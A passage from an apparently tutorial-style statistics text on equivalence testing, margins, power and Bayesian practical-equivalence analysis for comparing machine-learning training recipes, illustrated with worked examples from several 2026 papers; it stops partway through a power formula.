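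The results on the eight tasks rule out, at 95% confidence, that B is more than 0.54 points worse. A loss of that size would cost $270 a month, so the company should switch. If B saved only $200 a month, the break-even point would be 0.4 points, and the same data would not support switching. This calculation gives a margin in only one direction, so it suits a non-inferiority test.

Researchers often can't say how much a point of accuracy is worth, but an earlier study has measured how much the established recipe gained over a simpler one. They can then require the new recipe to keep a stated fraction of that gain. Suppose that B once beat a plain baseline by 4 points, and that A is a cheaper substitute for B. A team that wants to keep at least half the gain can accept A being up to 2 points worse than B. A passes that test on the eight tasks (p = 0.030).

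But the 4-point gain is an estimate. If its 95% interval runs from 2 to 6 points, the true gain may be only 2, and half of that is one point. At a one-point margin the p-value is 0.28, so the team can't switch. For this reason, medical non-inferiority trials often base the margin on the lower end of the interval.

*Learned but Not Read* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes an equivalence analysis with margins based on gains the researchers had already measured. The paper studies models that predict where people look when they search a picture, and compares two ways of using a map of likely locations. One trains the model to produce its predictions through the map, and the other trains the map as a side task and reads the locations off it afterwards. The two methods differed by 0.001 on a similarity score called ScanMatch, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to +0.006.

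Reading locations off the map and using a better stopping rule had together raised ScanMatch from 0.364 to 0.519. A margin of one fifth of that gain would be 0.031, and the interval fits easily inside it. However, the gain and the difference come from the same test set, and the researchers designed the new method after seeing results on that set. They label the equivalence analysis exploratory. A gain measured in an earlier study would have been a firmer basis for the margin.

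Drug regulators set the margin themselves instead of leaving it to the researcher. To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company normally has to show that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average absorption, generic to original, lies between 80% and 125%. Because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80, the conclusion is the same whichever drug is the numerator. On a logarithmic scale, the limits are plus or minus 0.223, the margin in the pig-feed example. Regulators use a narrower range for drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin, where a small change in dose can be dangerous.

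Machine learning has no standard margin like the 80% to 125% range used for drugs, and copying that range would not supply one. If the range applied to accuracy, a recipe that scores 72% would count as equivalent to one that scores 90%. If it applied to error rates, the 90% recipe's 10% error rate could rise only to 12.5%, which is an accuracy of 87.5%. The allowed loss would be 18 points or 2.5 points, depending on how the researcher describes the scores. The drug range works partly because regulators also fixed what companies must measure.

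### Margins taken from the data

A researcher with no basis for choosing a margin can still calculate the narrowest one the data support, which is about ±1.8 points for the eight tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, reports such a margin for each planned comparison that found no clear effect. It calls these margins "exclusion bounds" and does not call the results equivalent, because nobody had decided beforehand that effects within those bounds would not matter.

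In one of the paper's comparisons, with a sample of 33, the estimated effect was −0.082 standard deviations and the bound was ±0.427, a result the paper treats as inconclusive. In another, with a sample of 55, the estimate was further from zero (+0.214) but the bound was narrower (±0.344). An estimate close to zero is therefore a poor guide to how large an effect the data rule out.

Setting the margin as a multiple of the standard error is worse, because it can turn an equivalence test back into the faulty inference it was meant to replace. With eight tasks, the equivalence test passes when the size of the average difference plus 1.895 standard errors is less than the margin. If the margin is k standard errors, this condition becomes

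|d̄| / SE < k − 1.895.

The ordinary paired t-test is non-significant when |d̄| / SE is below 2.365. If the margin is k standard errors with k = 4.26, the equivalence test has the same condition, so the researcher will find parity exactly when the ordinary test finds no significant difference. For the eight tasks, that margin would be 2.6 points. A smaller k makes the equivalence test stricter, but noisier data still widen the margin as fast as they widen the confidence interval.

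A margin based on the seed standard deviation, σ, is more defensible than one based on the standard error. Extra runs shrink the standard error but not σ, so a larger experiment makes real parity easier to establish. A half-point difference between recipes can matter even when retraining either one moves the score by two points, because the luck of the seed averages out over many models while a worse recipe lowers their average. A team that trains twenty models with a recipe that is half a point worse should expect their average score to be half a point lower.

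Margins based on seed noise are also widest on the noisiest tasks. On RTE, the noisiest of the three MultiBERTs tasks, a gap must reach 16.9 points to stand out from seed noise. If that were the margin, a recipe that is truly ten points worse could be declared equivalent. Researchers can use seed noise to work out how many runs the experiment needs, but not how large a loss the recipe's users can accept.

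### Ten comparisons at three margins

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports equivalence tests at three margins, so readers can see how the verdicts change with the margin. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. The researchers asked whether the pattern of choices matters. One variant, Wide, picks 12 of 1,024 experts at once, while another, Deep, picks 4 in each of three rounds. Three more variants modify these two. The models have 76 to 85 million parameters, and each trained on 1.64 billion tokens of Wikipedia text.

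The researchers measured loss on held-out text, where lower is better, and compared the five variants in ten pairs. They also trained a model with a conventional router, which has about five times as many routing parameters, as an example of a recipe that should not count as equivalent. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of Wide, the best of the five, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The last column of this table applies the strict three-way rule from the robot study to that interval:

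| Margin (loss) | Pairs of variants found equivalent | Conventional router compared with Wide |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.02 | 5 of 10 | Different |
| ±0.03 | 10 of 10 | Undecided |
| ±0.05 | 10 of 10 | Equivalent |

The paper's main claim uses the margin of 0.03, which corresponds to about one point of perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at a perplexity of 34. But finding all five variants equivalent requires a margin of at least 0.030, while putting the conventional router clearly outside the margin requires one of 0.025 or less, so no margin does both.

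The ten-out-of-ten result is also narrow. Wide and Deep differed by 0.023, with a 90% interval from 0.017 to 0.030, so the upper end touches the margin. The pair would have failed at a margin of 0.029. When the researchers also resampled neighbouring batches of text together in groups of five, the interval reached 0.031, but they still counted the pair as equivalent.

Ternovtsii and Bilak justify their margin of 0.03 by comparing it with their seed noise and with the conventional router's lead of 0.033. Both figures come from their own runs, so they could not have given this justification before seeing the results. The lead is the better reason, because it is a gain that somebody might want to keep. But the margin is about 90% of that gain, so a variant could lose most of it and still count as equivalent.

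The seed results show why the researchers did not rely on ordinary significance tests. Two runs of Wide that differed only in their seeds had losses 0.013 apart, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.021, which excludes zero. Six of the ten pairs of variants also differed significantly. But like McNemar's test, the test they used compares finished models rather than recipes, because it resampled batches of held-out text.

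For the same reason, the equivalence tests compare particular trained models. The researchers also trained every variant with three seeds, so the recipes themselves can be tested. The largest gap between the three-seed averages is 0.61 points of perplexity. Calculated from the published scores, its 90% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.76, and the intervals for all ten pairs lie within ±1 point. The claim of parity therefore holds for the recipes at that margin, though with three seeds each, the intervals depend heavily on assuming that scores are normally distributed.

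A margin on one measure does not imply any particular margin on another. At a margin of two percentage points, only one of nine comparisons among three of the variants on three multiple-choice benchmarks showed equivalence. Wide had the lowest loss of the three variants but also the lowest accuracy on two of the benchmarks. The models scored close to chance, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about which variant is better.

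### A margin as large as the effect in dispute

A margin can be too wide for the argument it is meant to support. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied why language models fail at puzzles that need many exact steps, such as sorting a scrambled list by swapping neighbouring items. One possible explanation is that models tend to stop reasoning too early. The researchers argued that, if so, a prompt that encourages longer reasoning should raise accuracy by more than 10 points. They believed the models' architecture sets the limit, and predicted a gain of less than 2 points.

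Across twelve models, the prompt raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, with p-values above 0.35. The researchers then ran an equivalence test with a margin of ±5 points, and it passed. Elsewhere in the paper, they also set five points as the threshold for counting an improvement from fine-tuning as evidence for the rival explanation. They acknowledge that passing the test is compatible with an effect close to that threshold.

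The test counts against the rival prediction of more than 10 points. Testing the researchers' own prediction of less than 2 points would require a margin of ±2. For four of the models, the paper reports p-values between 0.37 and 0.44. Assuming these come from paired t-tests on three runs, the 90% intervals extend to gains of 2.8 to 3.5 points. All four models therefore pass at ±5 but would fail at ±2, so the data don't settle the researchers' own prediction.

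The three runs are also weak evidence. Guo, Wu and Yiu set the models to choose their most probable answer every time, so the runs differ only because of small irregularities in the hardware and the providers' servers. The spread between them doesn't show how much the result would change with different puzzles. A paired test on the 5,000 puzzles each model attempted under each prompt would have been much more informative, but the researchers had not kept a record linking each puzzle's result across the prompts. They call their equivalence claim "suggestive" until someone runs that test.

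### Parity on average and parity on every task

When the margin applies to the average difference, gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. Suppose recipe B scores ten points higher than A on four tasks and ten points lower on four others. The average difference is zero, and more training runs will only estimate that zero more precisely. If σ is 0.5 points and each recipe has five runs per task, the average difference has a standard error of 0.11. It would then be easy to show that the recipes are equivalent on average within ±0.5 points, even though they differ by ten points on every task.

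The usual interval across tasks gives some protection because it counts variation between tasks as noise. With these eight tasks, the interval would be about ±7 points, so the researcher could not claim parity. With 400 tasks split the same way, the interval would be about ±0.8 points, and the average would pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin.

The average over a large suite can also hide a large loss on one task. Suppose B matches A exactly on 29 tasks and loses 30 points on the thirtieth. The average difference is −1 point. If one task out of n loses x points and the others don't change, the average difference is −x/n and its standard error is x/n, so the t statistic is always −1. The loss is therefore never significant in a paired t-test, whether it is 3 points or 90. The Wilcoxon test drops the 29 ties, which leaves a single task and a p-value of 1. In this example, the 90%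 interval for the average difference runs from −2.7 to +0.7, so B would pass even an equivalence test with a margin of ±3 points.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how people will use the model. Someone whose questions resemble the benchmark mixture will see roughly the average change, while someone who uses the model only for the thirtieth task will see a 30-point drop. If a paper has shown parity on average, its claim should include the words "on average". Claiming that a cheaper recipe preserves a model's abilities usually requires parity on every task.

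Showing parity on every task requires several runs in each cell, because the researcher has to estimate each task's difference separately. In the running example, if σ is 1.23 points, each task's difference has a 90% interval of about ±2.9 points. That is too wide for any task to pass at a two-point margin, although the average over the eight tasks passed.

### The rule that every task must pass

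To claim parity on every task, the researcher runs one equivalence test per task, each at the 5% level, and makes the claim only if all pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the claim is that every task's true difference lies inside the margin (an intersection), and the null hypothesis is that at least one lies at or beyond it (a union).

Running twenty tests usually calls for a correction such as Holm's, but this rule needs none because it claims equivalence only when every task passes. The two halves of TOST need no correction for the same reason. If the true difference on task 4 is outside the margin, a false claim requires the test on task 4 to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of tasks and any correlation between their results, as long as each task's test is valid.

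A multiple-testing correction is necessary when passing on any one of several tasks is enough to support a claim. If a researcher runs equivalence tests at the 5% level on twenty tasks whose true differences all lie exactly at the margin, about one will pass by chance. A researcher who drops the joint claim and reports "parity on task 7" has had twenty chances to find such a result and should correct for them.

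The joint rule reduces power because every task must pass. If each test has an 80% chance of passing when the recipes are truly equivalent, and the results are independent, three tasks all pass 51% of the time and eight tasks only 17% of the time. An 80% chance of passing all eight requires about 97% power on each. Positive correlation between tasks reduces the loss, but one noisy task can still block a claim that the other seven support, and adding tasks makes the claim harder to establish.

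The researcher can reduce this problem without giving up the protection. A task that matters less can have a wider margin, provided that the researcher sets it beforehand. Alternatively, the researcher can require parity on average within a narrow margin and, for each task, a non-inferiority test against a larger loss that nobody would accept. Both parts must pass, so by the same argument, the rate of false claims is at most 5%. With margins of ±1 point on the average and 5 points on any task, the example with 30 tasks would fail both parts.

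### Three tasks and a margin fixed in advance

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, required every task to pass. The "alignment tax" is the ability that a model loses when its developers train it to behave as people prefer. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The training changed only an add-on equal in size to 0.034% of the model's parameters. An extra term in the training objective kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

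Yuan tested the model before and after this training on three tasks about company filings, with 160 questions each:

- **Extraction:** copy the company's ticker symbol, the section and the filing date out of a passage.
- **Json:** write a structured request that a software tool can read.
- **Router:** reply with one of five fixed labels that say what kind of question the user has asked.

Yuan trained the same starting model with eight seeds, using the first two as a pilot. Before running the other six, Yuan set the margin at ±5 points, or 8 questions out of 160, and wrote down what each possible outcome would mean. Yuan calls the margin "researcher judgment, not derived from an external standard". Setting it in advance prevented Yuan from fitting it to the results, but someone who processes financial filings might not accept 8 extra errors in 160. The code and plans became public only after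 the study, so only Yuan's own records show when the plans were written.

Each task had to meet three conditions. The 90% interval for the average change across seeds had to lie inside the margin, and so did a second interval, calculated by resampling the test questions. The change also had to be no more than 5 points in at least seven of the eight seeds. If all three tasks met these conditions, Yuan would report that preference training had preserved the model's abilities. Otherwise, the paper would report each task separately.

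| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across questions | Seeds within ±5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Equivalent |
| Json | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Equivalence not shown |
| Router | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | Not equivalent |

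The joint claim failed. On router, the best seed lost 17 points and the worst lost 45. Some failures were labels the model made up in the style of the real ones, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Without the two pilot seeds, the average changes were −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50, and all three verdicts stayed the same.

The json result depends on whether the interval is computed across seeds or across questions. Across seeds, the interval lies inside the margin, so the average loss on these 160 questions is probably less than 5 points. Across questions, it extends to −5.31 because the losses are concentrated on a few questions. Eight seeds produced 45 new errors on 17 questions, and five of those questions account for 28 of the errors. The interval across questions allows for the possibility that a different set would contain more of these difficult questions. Neither interval contains zero, so json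 did get worse, but these data are not enough to tell whether it got worse by more than 5 points.

A slightly different margin would have changed only the json verdict. Under Yuan's three conditions and with the published results, extraction would pass at any margin down to about ±3.2 points, json would pass at ±5.4, and router would need about ±36. Readers can argue about whether json is equivalent, but no sensible margin would make router pass.

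After the joint claim failed, the extraction verdict became one of three separate results, so the argument against correcting for multiple tests no longer applied to it. A correction would not change the verdict, because the one-sided p-value across seeds is below 0.001 and even the strictest simple correction for three tests requires only a p-value below 0.017.

The scoring rule mattered as much as the margin. In the pilot, one seed's extraction score fell to 55% partway through training. The model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and when Yuan counted the two as the same, the score was 98.1%. Yuan settled on the new rule before the main experiment, in which the average score at that stage was 61.6% under the old rule and 98.8% under the new one. An equivalence test on the old scores would have shown a large loss of ability when only the format had changed.

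A Wilcoxon test on the three average changes would not have detected the router result. All three changes are negative, so the p-value is 0.25, the lowest possible with three tasks. The paired t-test gives 0.35. A researcher who reads non-significance as equality would report that preference training makes no difference across tasks, although router lost 30 points with a 90% interval far from zero. An equivalence test on the average of the three tasks would at least not show that the recipes are equivalent, since its 90% interval runs from about −39 to +16 points.

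## Reporting the range of differences that remain possible

The experiment with eight tasks shows neither a difference between the recipes nor equivalence within a one-point margin. Many papers would report only "no significant difference", which omits that the same data rule out a five-point lead for either recipe. The researcher can also report the effect-size envelope, the range of true differences that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence. For the eight tasks, the 90% envelope is the interval that the equivalence test used, from −0.54 to +1.79 points. The paper could say that B led by 0.6 points on average, and that the data are compatible with B being anywhere from about half a point worse to 1.8 points better.

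### The tightest margin the data support

The narrowest margin at which the equivalence test passes is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval,

|d̄| + t* × SE,

which for the eight tasks is 0.625 + 1.895 × 0.616, or 1.79 points.

A margin taken from the data can't support a claim of parity, but it is still a valid bound on the true difference. If B is truly better by Δ points, the bound falls below Δ only when the observed average difference is more than t* standard errors below Δ, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same holds if A is better. Readers can therefore compare the bound with their own margins. At 90% confidence the bound would be 1.50 points, and at 99% it would be 2.47.

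The bound hides the direction of the difference, so a paper should print both ends of the interval as well.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports the tightest margin in place of a pass or fail. The study tests whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. It compares a model's answers after an alteration with its answers after a sham run, in which nothing changed. Over 11,216 such pairs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Ferrara bounds the advantage over guessing at 0.15 percentage points. (The published formula omits the absolute value, which is harmless here but would make the bound too small for a score below 0.5.)

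A tight bound means little if the test could not have detected an effect, so Ferrara also trained a model to report the alterations. In the same test, that model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

The bound applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers, because that is all the test measured. One of the two models in the main experiment gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, so the AUROC of its answers was exactly 0.5, which is chance. But its confidence in that answer separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

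### The minimum detectable effect

Papers often report two other numbers that are easy to mistake for the tightest supported margin:

| | What it describes | Depends on the observed average? | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest supported margin | True differences that remain possible | Yes | 1.79 points |
| Minimum detectable effect | Differences the test would probably detect | No | 2.0 points at 80% power |
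| Noise floor | Gaps between runs of one recipe | No | 3.4 points per task, if σ is 1.23 |

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that would give a significant result with a stated probability, usually 80%. It is roughly the standard error times the sum of two critical values, one for significance and one for power. For a paired t-test on the eight tasks, this is (2.365 + 0.896) × 0.616, or about 2.0 points.

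The minimum detectable effect of 2.0 points is close to the tightest margin of 1.79 only by coincidence. If the average difference had been zero with the same spread, the tightest margin would have been 1.17 points. If the average had been 1.4 points, the result would still not have been significant (p = 0.057), but the tightest margin would have been 2.57. The minimum detectable effect would have been 2.0 in both cases. In the second case, a researcher who wrote "our test could detect a two-point difference and found none" would be suggesting a limit of two points, even though the data would be compatible with a difference of 2.5.

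A test can have high power to detect a difference that its confidence interval still includes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compare five harnesses, the software that builds a model's prompts, runs its tools and decides when a job is finished. With 18 paired tasks scored from 0 to 1, their minimum detectable effect ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. On one small model, their own harness led a rival called goose by 0.221, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to +0.436. Judging by the width of that interval, the test had about a 95% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.4, yet the interval includes 0.4. Power describes how often the test would detect such a lead over many repetitions, while the interval depends on the one result they got, which was just short of significance and fits a lead of 0.4 better than no lead.

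Hoenig and Heisey's *The Abuse of Power* (2001) gives an even sharper example. An average of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 is barely non-significant, and its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, although the test has 97% power to detect a true value of 4.

Xu and colleagues appear to make this mistake in one of their null results. They report that on competition problems the untrained model never solved in 1,408 attempts, no self-training method produced more than one correct answer in 128 attempts. Their test had 80% power against a success rate of 2.4%, so they conclude that no method raised the success rate on such a problem above roughly 2.4%. But the test would miss a method with that success rate one time in five. The 95% upper limit on the success rate, given one success in 128 attempts, is about 3.7%.

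### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much scores differ between repeated measurements or runs of the same recipe. To measure it, Xu and colleagues repeatedly evaluated a frozen copy of their model in the same way as the trained ones. For each of 1,163 mathematics problems, they compared the share of 128 attempts that succeeded in one evaluation with the share in another. The largest change on any problem was 0.188 in their first estimate and 0.234 over twenty pairs of evaluations.

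This limit, which they call an "envelope", shows how far scores move when the true difference is zero. It differs from an effect-size envelope, which gives the true differences that remain possible after an experiment.

The figure grew because it is a maximum, which tends to rise as comparisons are added. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the gap between two such evaluations has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A gap of 0.234 is nearly four times that, about the largest gap chance would produce among thousands of comparisons. The twenty pairs come from only five evaluations, with each pair counted in both directions.

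A noise floor helps decide whether one particular change is real. After training with STaR, the model lost 106 problems that it had solved before, and its success rate on 58 of them fell by more than 0.234, the largest change the frozen model produced. With majority voting, the same was true of 60 of the 88 lost problems. The smaller losses may be real too, since a drop of 0.15 in the true success rate would still be below the floor. The floor also leaves out the seed noise that reversed the paper's comparison of the two methods, because the frozen model never trains.

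A difference below the noise floor is not evidence that the two recipes perform equally, for the same reason that seed noise makes a poor equivalence margin. With a seed standard deviation of 1.23 points, the noise floor for a single task is 3.4 points, and none of the eight observed differences reaches it. But even if recipe B were truly two points better on every task, almost 80% of the single-task differences would fall below that floor.

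The noise floor for one recipe's score also differs from the noise floor for a paired difference. Wang and Huang ran their harness on their smallest model in separate collections with the same configuration, and its average score fell from 0.664 to as low as 0.431. The harness's lead over goose changed much less in a repeat, from 0.51 to 0.48. However, that comparison excludes runs that the server cut short. With those runs included, the lead fell from 0.47 to 0.32.

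### A safety result that supports only a bound

Developers care whether further training makes a model less willing to refuse harmful requests, and wrongly concluding that it doesn't could cause harm. Xu and colleagues first tested this with ten prompts, and refusals fell by 10 points after self-training with STaR. They then wrote 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each, and ran the larger test three times on the same stored models.

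For the model trained by majority vote, the refusal rate changed by −0.015, −0.115 and −0.005 in three tests. Only the second change was significant, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to −0.034. The model was the same in all three tests, so if a team had run only one, whether it reported a safety loss could have depended on which one.

Xu and colleagues state only that any change is smaller than about eleven points, which they note is compatible with both no effect and one large enough to matter. The range is wide partly because four answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so 200 answers carry much less information than 200 separate prompts would. Allowing for this raised the standard error from about 0.03 to about 0.05.

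The eleven-point figure seems to come from the test's minimum detectable change, which the paper puts at 0.09 to 0.12. That quantity does not limit how large the true difference could be, but a proper calculation gives a similar answer here. The three results average −0.045, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.04 for each. If repeating the test on the same 50 prompts does not reduce that error, the lower limit is −0.045 − 1.645 × 0.04, or about −0.11. The claim therefore holds, but a lower average would have put the limit beyond eleven points.

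### Power calculated from the observed difference

Some statistical packages print "observed power" next to a non-significant result. This is the power the test would have if the true difference equaled the observed one. Researchers then argue that a non-significant result with high observed power supports equality.

Hoenig and Heisey show that this argument cannot work, because for a given test the p-value alone determines observed power. For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values give lower power. A clearly non-significant result therefore never has high observed power. For the eight tasks, p = 0.34 gives an observed power of about 14%. Any other eight differences with the same t-test p-value would also give 14%, whether B's average lead was 0.6 points or 6.

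Using observed power to judge evidence for zero difference also ranks experiments in the wrong order. With a large-sample test, a p-value of 0.06 corresponds to an observed power of 47%, and a p-value of 0.90 to 5%. The first experiment would therefore count as better evidence for zero difference, although its data fit zero much worse.

Hoenig and Heisey make the same objection to the minimum detectable effect. If two experiments find the same average difference, the more precise one has both a smaller minimum detectable effect and a smaller p-value, so it seems to support and contradict the null hypothesis at once. The objection is weaker here because a precise experiment can be good evidence both that a difference is not zero and that it is small, as in the forty-task version of the running example.

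Even Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), a blog post defending some power calculations based on observed effects, accepts that they are often uninformative for a single test. A later post on the same blog, *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), relays a warning against extending the criticism to every power analysis done after data collection. The warning seems right, because the researcher with eight tasks can sensibly use the spread across them to plan a larger experiment, provided the difference to be detected is not taken from those same tasks.

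### The probability that two recipes are practically equal

Readers usually want to know how probable it is that the recipes are equal for practical purposes. P-values and confidence intervals do not give this probability. A Bayesian analysis does, but it needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each true difference was before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. The probability of practical equivalence is the posterior probability that the difference lies inside the margin, which Bayesians call the region of practical equivalence (ROPE).

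Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recommends this approach. With a prior that favours no particular value, the posterior for the average difference is a t distribution centred on the observed average, with the standard error as its scale. For the eight tasks and a one-point margin, the probabilities are:

- B is better by more than a point: 28%
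- the difference is within a point: 70%
- A is better by more than a point: 2%

The two outer probabilities equal the one-sided p-values from TOST. Williams suggests declaring practical equivalence when at least 95% of the probability is inside the region. By this rule, the result is undecided for a region of ±1 point, but the recipes count as equivalent for ±2 points, where the region contains 97%. The rule is slightly stricter than TOST because it adds the two outer probabilities, while TOST uses only the larger. The narrowest region that passes is ±1.81 points under this rule and ±1.79 under TOST.

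Benavoli and colleagues derive the 95% threshold from how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. If it is 20 times as bad, the analyst should decide only when the chance of being wrong is below one in 20. With a 70% probability of practical equality, claiming parity within one point would make sense only if a false claim were at most about three times as bad as staying undecided.

When the scores have no natural scale, Williams gives a default region of ±0.1 standard deviations of the differences. For the eight tasks that is ±0.17 points, and the probability that the true average difference lies in that region is only 13%. Even if the average difference across tasks were exactly zero, it would take almost 400 tasks to raise that probability to 95%, so the default is of little use for a handful of benchmarks.

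Benavoli and colleagues applied a one-point region to 540 comparisons, ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 datasets. Of these, 341 were not significant, and the probability of practical equality exceeded 95% in only 74 of the 341 (22%). Forty of those 74 came from one pair, a decision-tree method called J48 and a close variant, J48gr. Without that pair, the rate is 12%.

They also compared classifiers across all 54 datasets with a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test. It estimates how often the typical difference falls inside the region or on either side of it, and then gives the probability that each outcome is the most common:

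| Pair | Ordinary Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Practically equal | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| J48 and J48gr | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The differences in the first two pairs are both non-significant, but one pair is very probably equal in practice on most datasets and the other almost certainly isn't. That other pair, Naive Bayes and J48, often differs by more than a point, but the better classifier changes from one dataset to another. Only the third pair differs significantly, and it is the one most clearly equal in practice.

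### Bayes factors for a null result

A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, like those used earlier to weigh non-significant results, but its alternative usually covers a range of true differences. The Bayes factor for a null result is the probability of the data if the true difference is zero, divided by their probability under the alternative. By convention, a value above 3 counts as substantial evidence for a zero difference over the alternative.

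In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues used Bayes factors and equivalence tests to re-examine a large project that repeated cancer-biology experiments. The project had counted a null result as replicated if both the original study and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of 15 null effects met that standard.

Pawel and colleagues ran equivalence tests with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. Both studies passed in only 4 of the 15 cases. The Bayes factor exceeded 3 in both studies in only one case. To get back to 11 successes, the margin would have to be more than 2 standard deviations, or effects of almost 20 standard deviations would have to be ordinary under the Bayes factor's alternative hypothesis.

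The Bayes factor and the equivalence test can also disagree. In one set of experiments with 514 and 1,153 observations, the data ruled out an effect of exactly zero but fitted effects inside the margin, so the Bayes factor indicated a difference while the equivalence test indicated equivalence. Both results were correct, because the two methods test different hypotheses. Two training recipes are almost never exactly equal, so whether their difference falls inside the margin is usually the more relevant question.

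### How much the prior counts with few tasks

The analyst has to choose the alternative before calculating a Bayes factor. If the prior for the true difference is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, the formula that Pawel and colleagues use becomes

Bayes factor = √(1 + s²/SE²) × exp[−½ (d̄²/SE² − d̄²/(SE² + s²))].

This treats the standard error as known, which is optimistic with eight tasks. Applied to the running example, it gives the last column of this table. The middle columns use the same priors for the probability that the true difference is within one point:

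| Prior standard deviation s (points) | Within ±1 before the data | Within ±1 after the data | Bayes factor for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 97% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 68% | 85% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 38% | 76% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 16% | 73% | 4.9 |

With the narrowest prior, the probability that the difference is within a point is 97%, so the researcher could declare parity. But that probability was already 95% under the prior, before anyone trained a model. Widening the prior lowers this probability but raises the Bayes factor in favor of zero, which counts as "substantial" evidence with the widest prior. The Bayes factor rises because a wider prior gives more of its weight to large differences that the data contradict, so zero fits better by comparison. Once s is much larger than the standard error, doubling it roughly doubles the Bayes factor, however many tasks there are.

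The prior's effect on the posterior probability shrinks with more data. With s set to one point and the spread from the running example, the prior pulls the estimated difference 38% of the way to zero with five tasks, 27% with eight and 5% with 54.

Benavoli and colleagues use a different kind of prior in their tests across datasets. They add one invented dataset inside the region of practical equivalence, with half the weight of a real one. Moving it far to either side hardly changes their results with 54 datasets. With a handful of tasks it matters a great deal. Suppose every observed difference falls inside the margin, and the researcher uses their simpler test, based on the sign test, to ask how probable it is that at least 90% of similar tasks would also fall inside:

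| Tasks, all inside the margin | Invented dataset inside | Invented dataset outside |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 68% |
| 8 | 100% | 80% |
| 54 | 100% | 99.9% |

The middle column shows the default setting. This setting gives complete certainty from five tasks because the method assigns no probability to outcomes that are absent from both the data and the invented dataset.

### The argument over error rates

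The main frequentist objection is that a posterior probability does not limit how often researchers wrongly claim practical equivalence. Suppose the recipes truly differ by one point, exactly the equivalence margin. With the narrow prior (s = 0.5) and the 95% rule, the researcher with eight tasks would declare practical equivalence about 44% of the time. TOST would do so at most 5% of the time.

The rule does badly when the true difference is at the one-point margin, but such differences are rare under this prior. A Bayesian can correctly reply that no more than 5% of the parity claims will be wrong overall if the prior describes recipes correctly. Nobody can check that condition from eight differences.

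Another reply is that the methods need not disagree. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) notes that for a fixed sample size and margin, the observed difference and spread determine the result of every method. In its simulations, Bayes factors, posterior intervals and frequentist equivalence tests could be tuned to produce almost identical rates of equivalence claims. A Bayesian who wants a 5% error rate can therefore choose a threshold that achieves it, though that threshold will no longer be the conventional Bayes factor of 3 or 95% posterior interval.

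*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) argues from a Bayesian standpoint that frequentist tests can quantify evidence only against the default hypothesis. This is a fair objection to treating a non-significant Wilcoxon test as evidence that two recipes are equal. It applies less to TOST, whose default hypothesis is that the recipes differ by at least a chosen margin, so evidence against that hypothesis is evidence for parity.

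Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting both the equivalence test and the Bayesian analysis rather than asking which is better. They also recommend fixing the margin and the prior in advance, then repeating the analyses with other choices. For a published claim of parity based on five to eight tasks, the interval and the equivalence test should come first, because readers who disagree about the prior can still use them. The Bayesian analysis is most useful when earlier comparisons of similar recipes supply a prior that those readers would accept.

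## How many runs and tasks a parity claim needs

Suppose the two recipes in the running example are equal on average, and the differences on eight new tasks would vary as much as those on the original eight. An equivalence test on the new tasks with a margin of ±1 point would then show parity less than 10% of the time. A researcher can calculate this chance before training any models, along with how many runs and tasks would raise it to 80%.

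### The power of an equivalence test

TOST at the 5% level shows parity when the 90% interval fits inside the margin. If the researcher knew the standard error exactly, that interval would extend 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed average difference d̄. Parity therefore requires

−δ + 1.645 × SE < d̄ < δ − 1.645 × SE.

The observed average varies around the true difference Δ with a standard deviation of SE. The probability that it lands between those limits is

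power = Φ((δ − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1,

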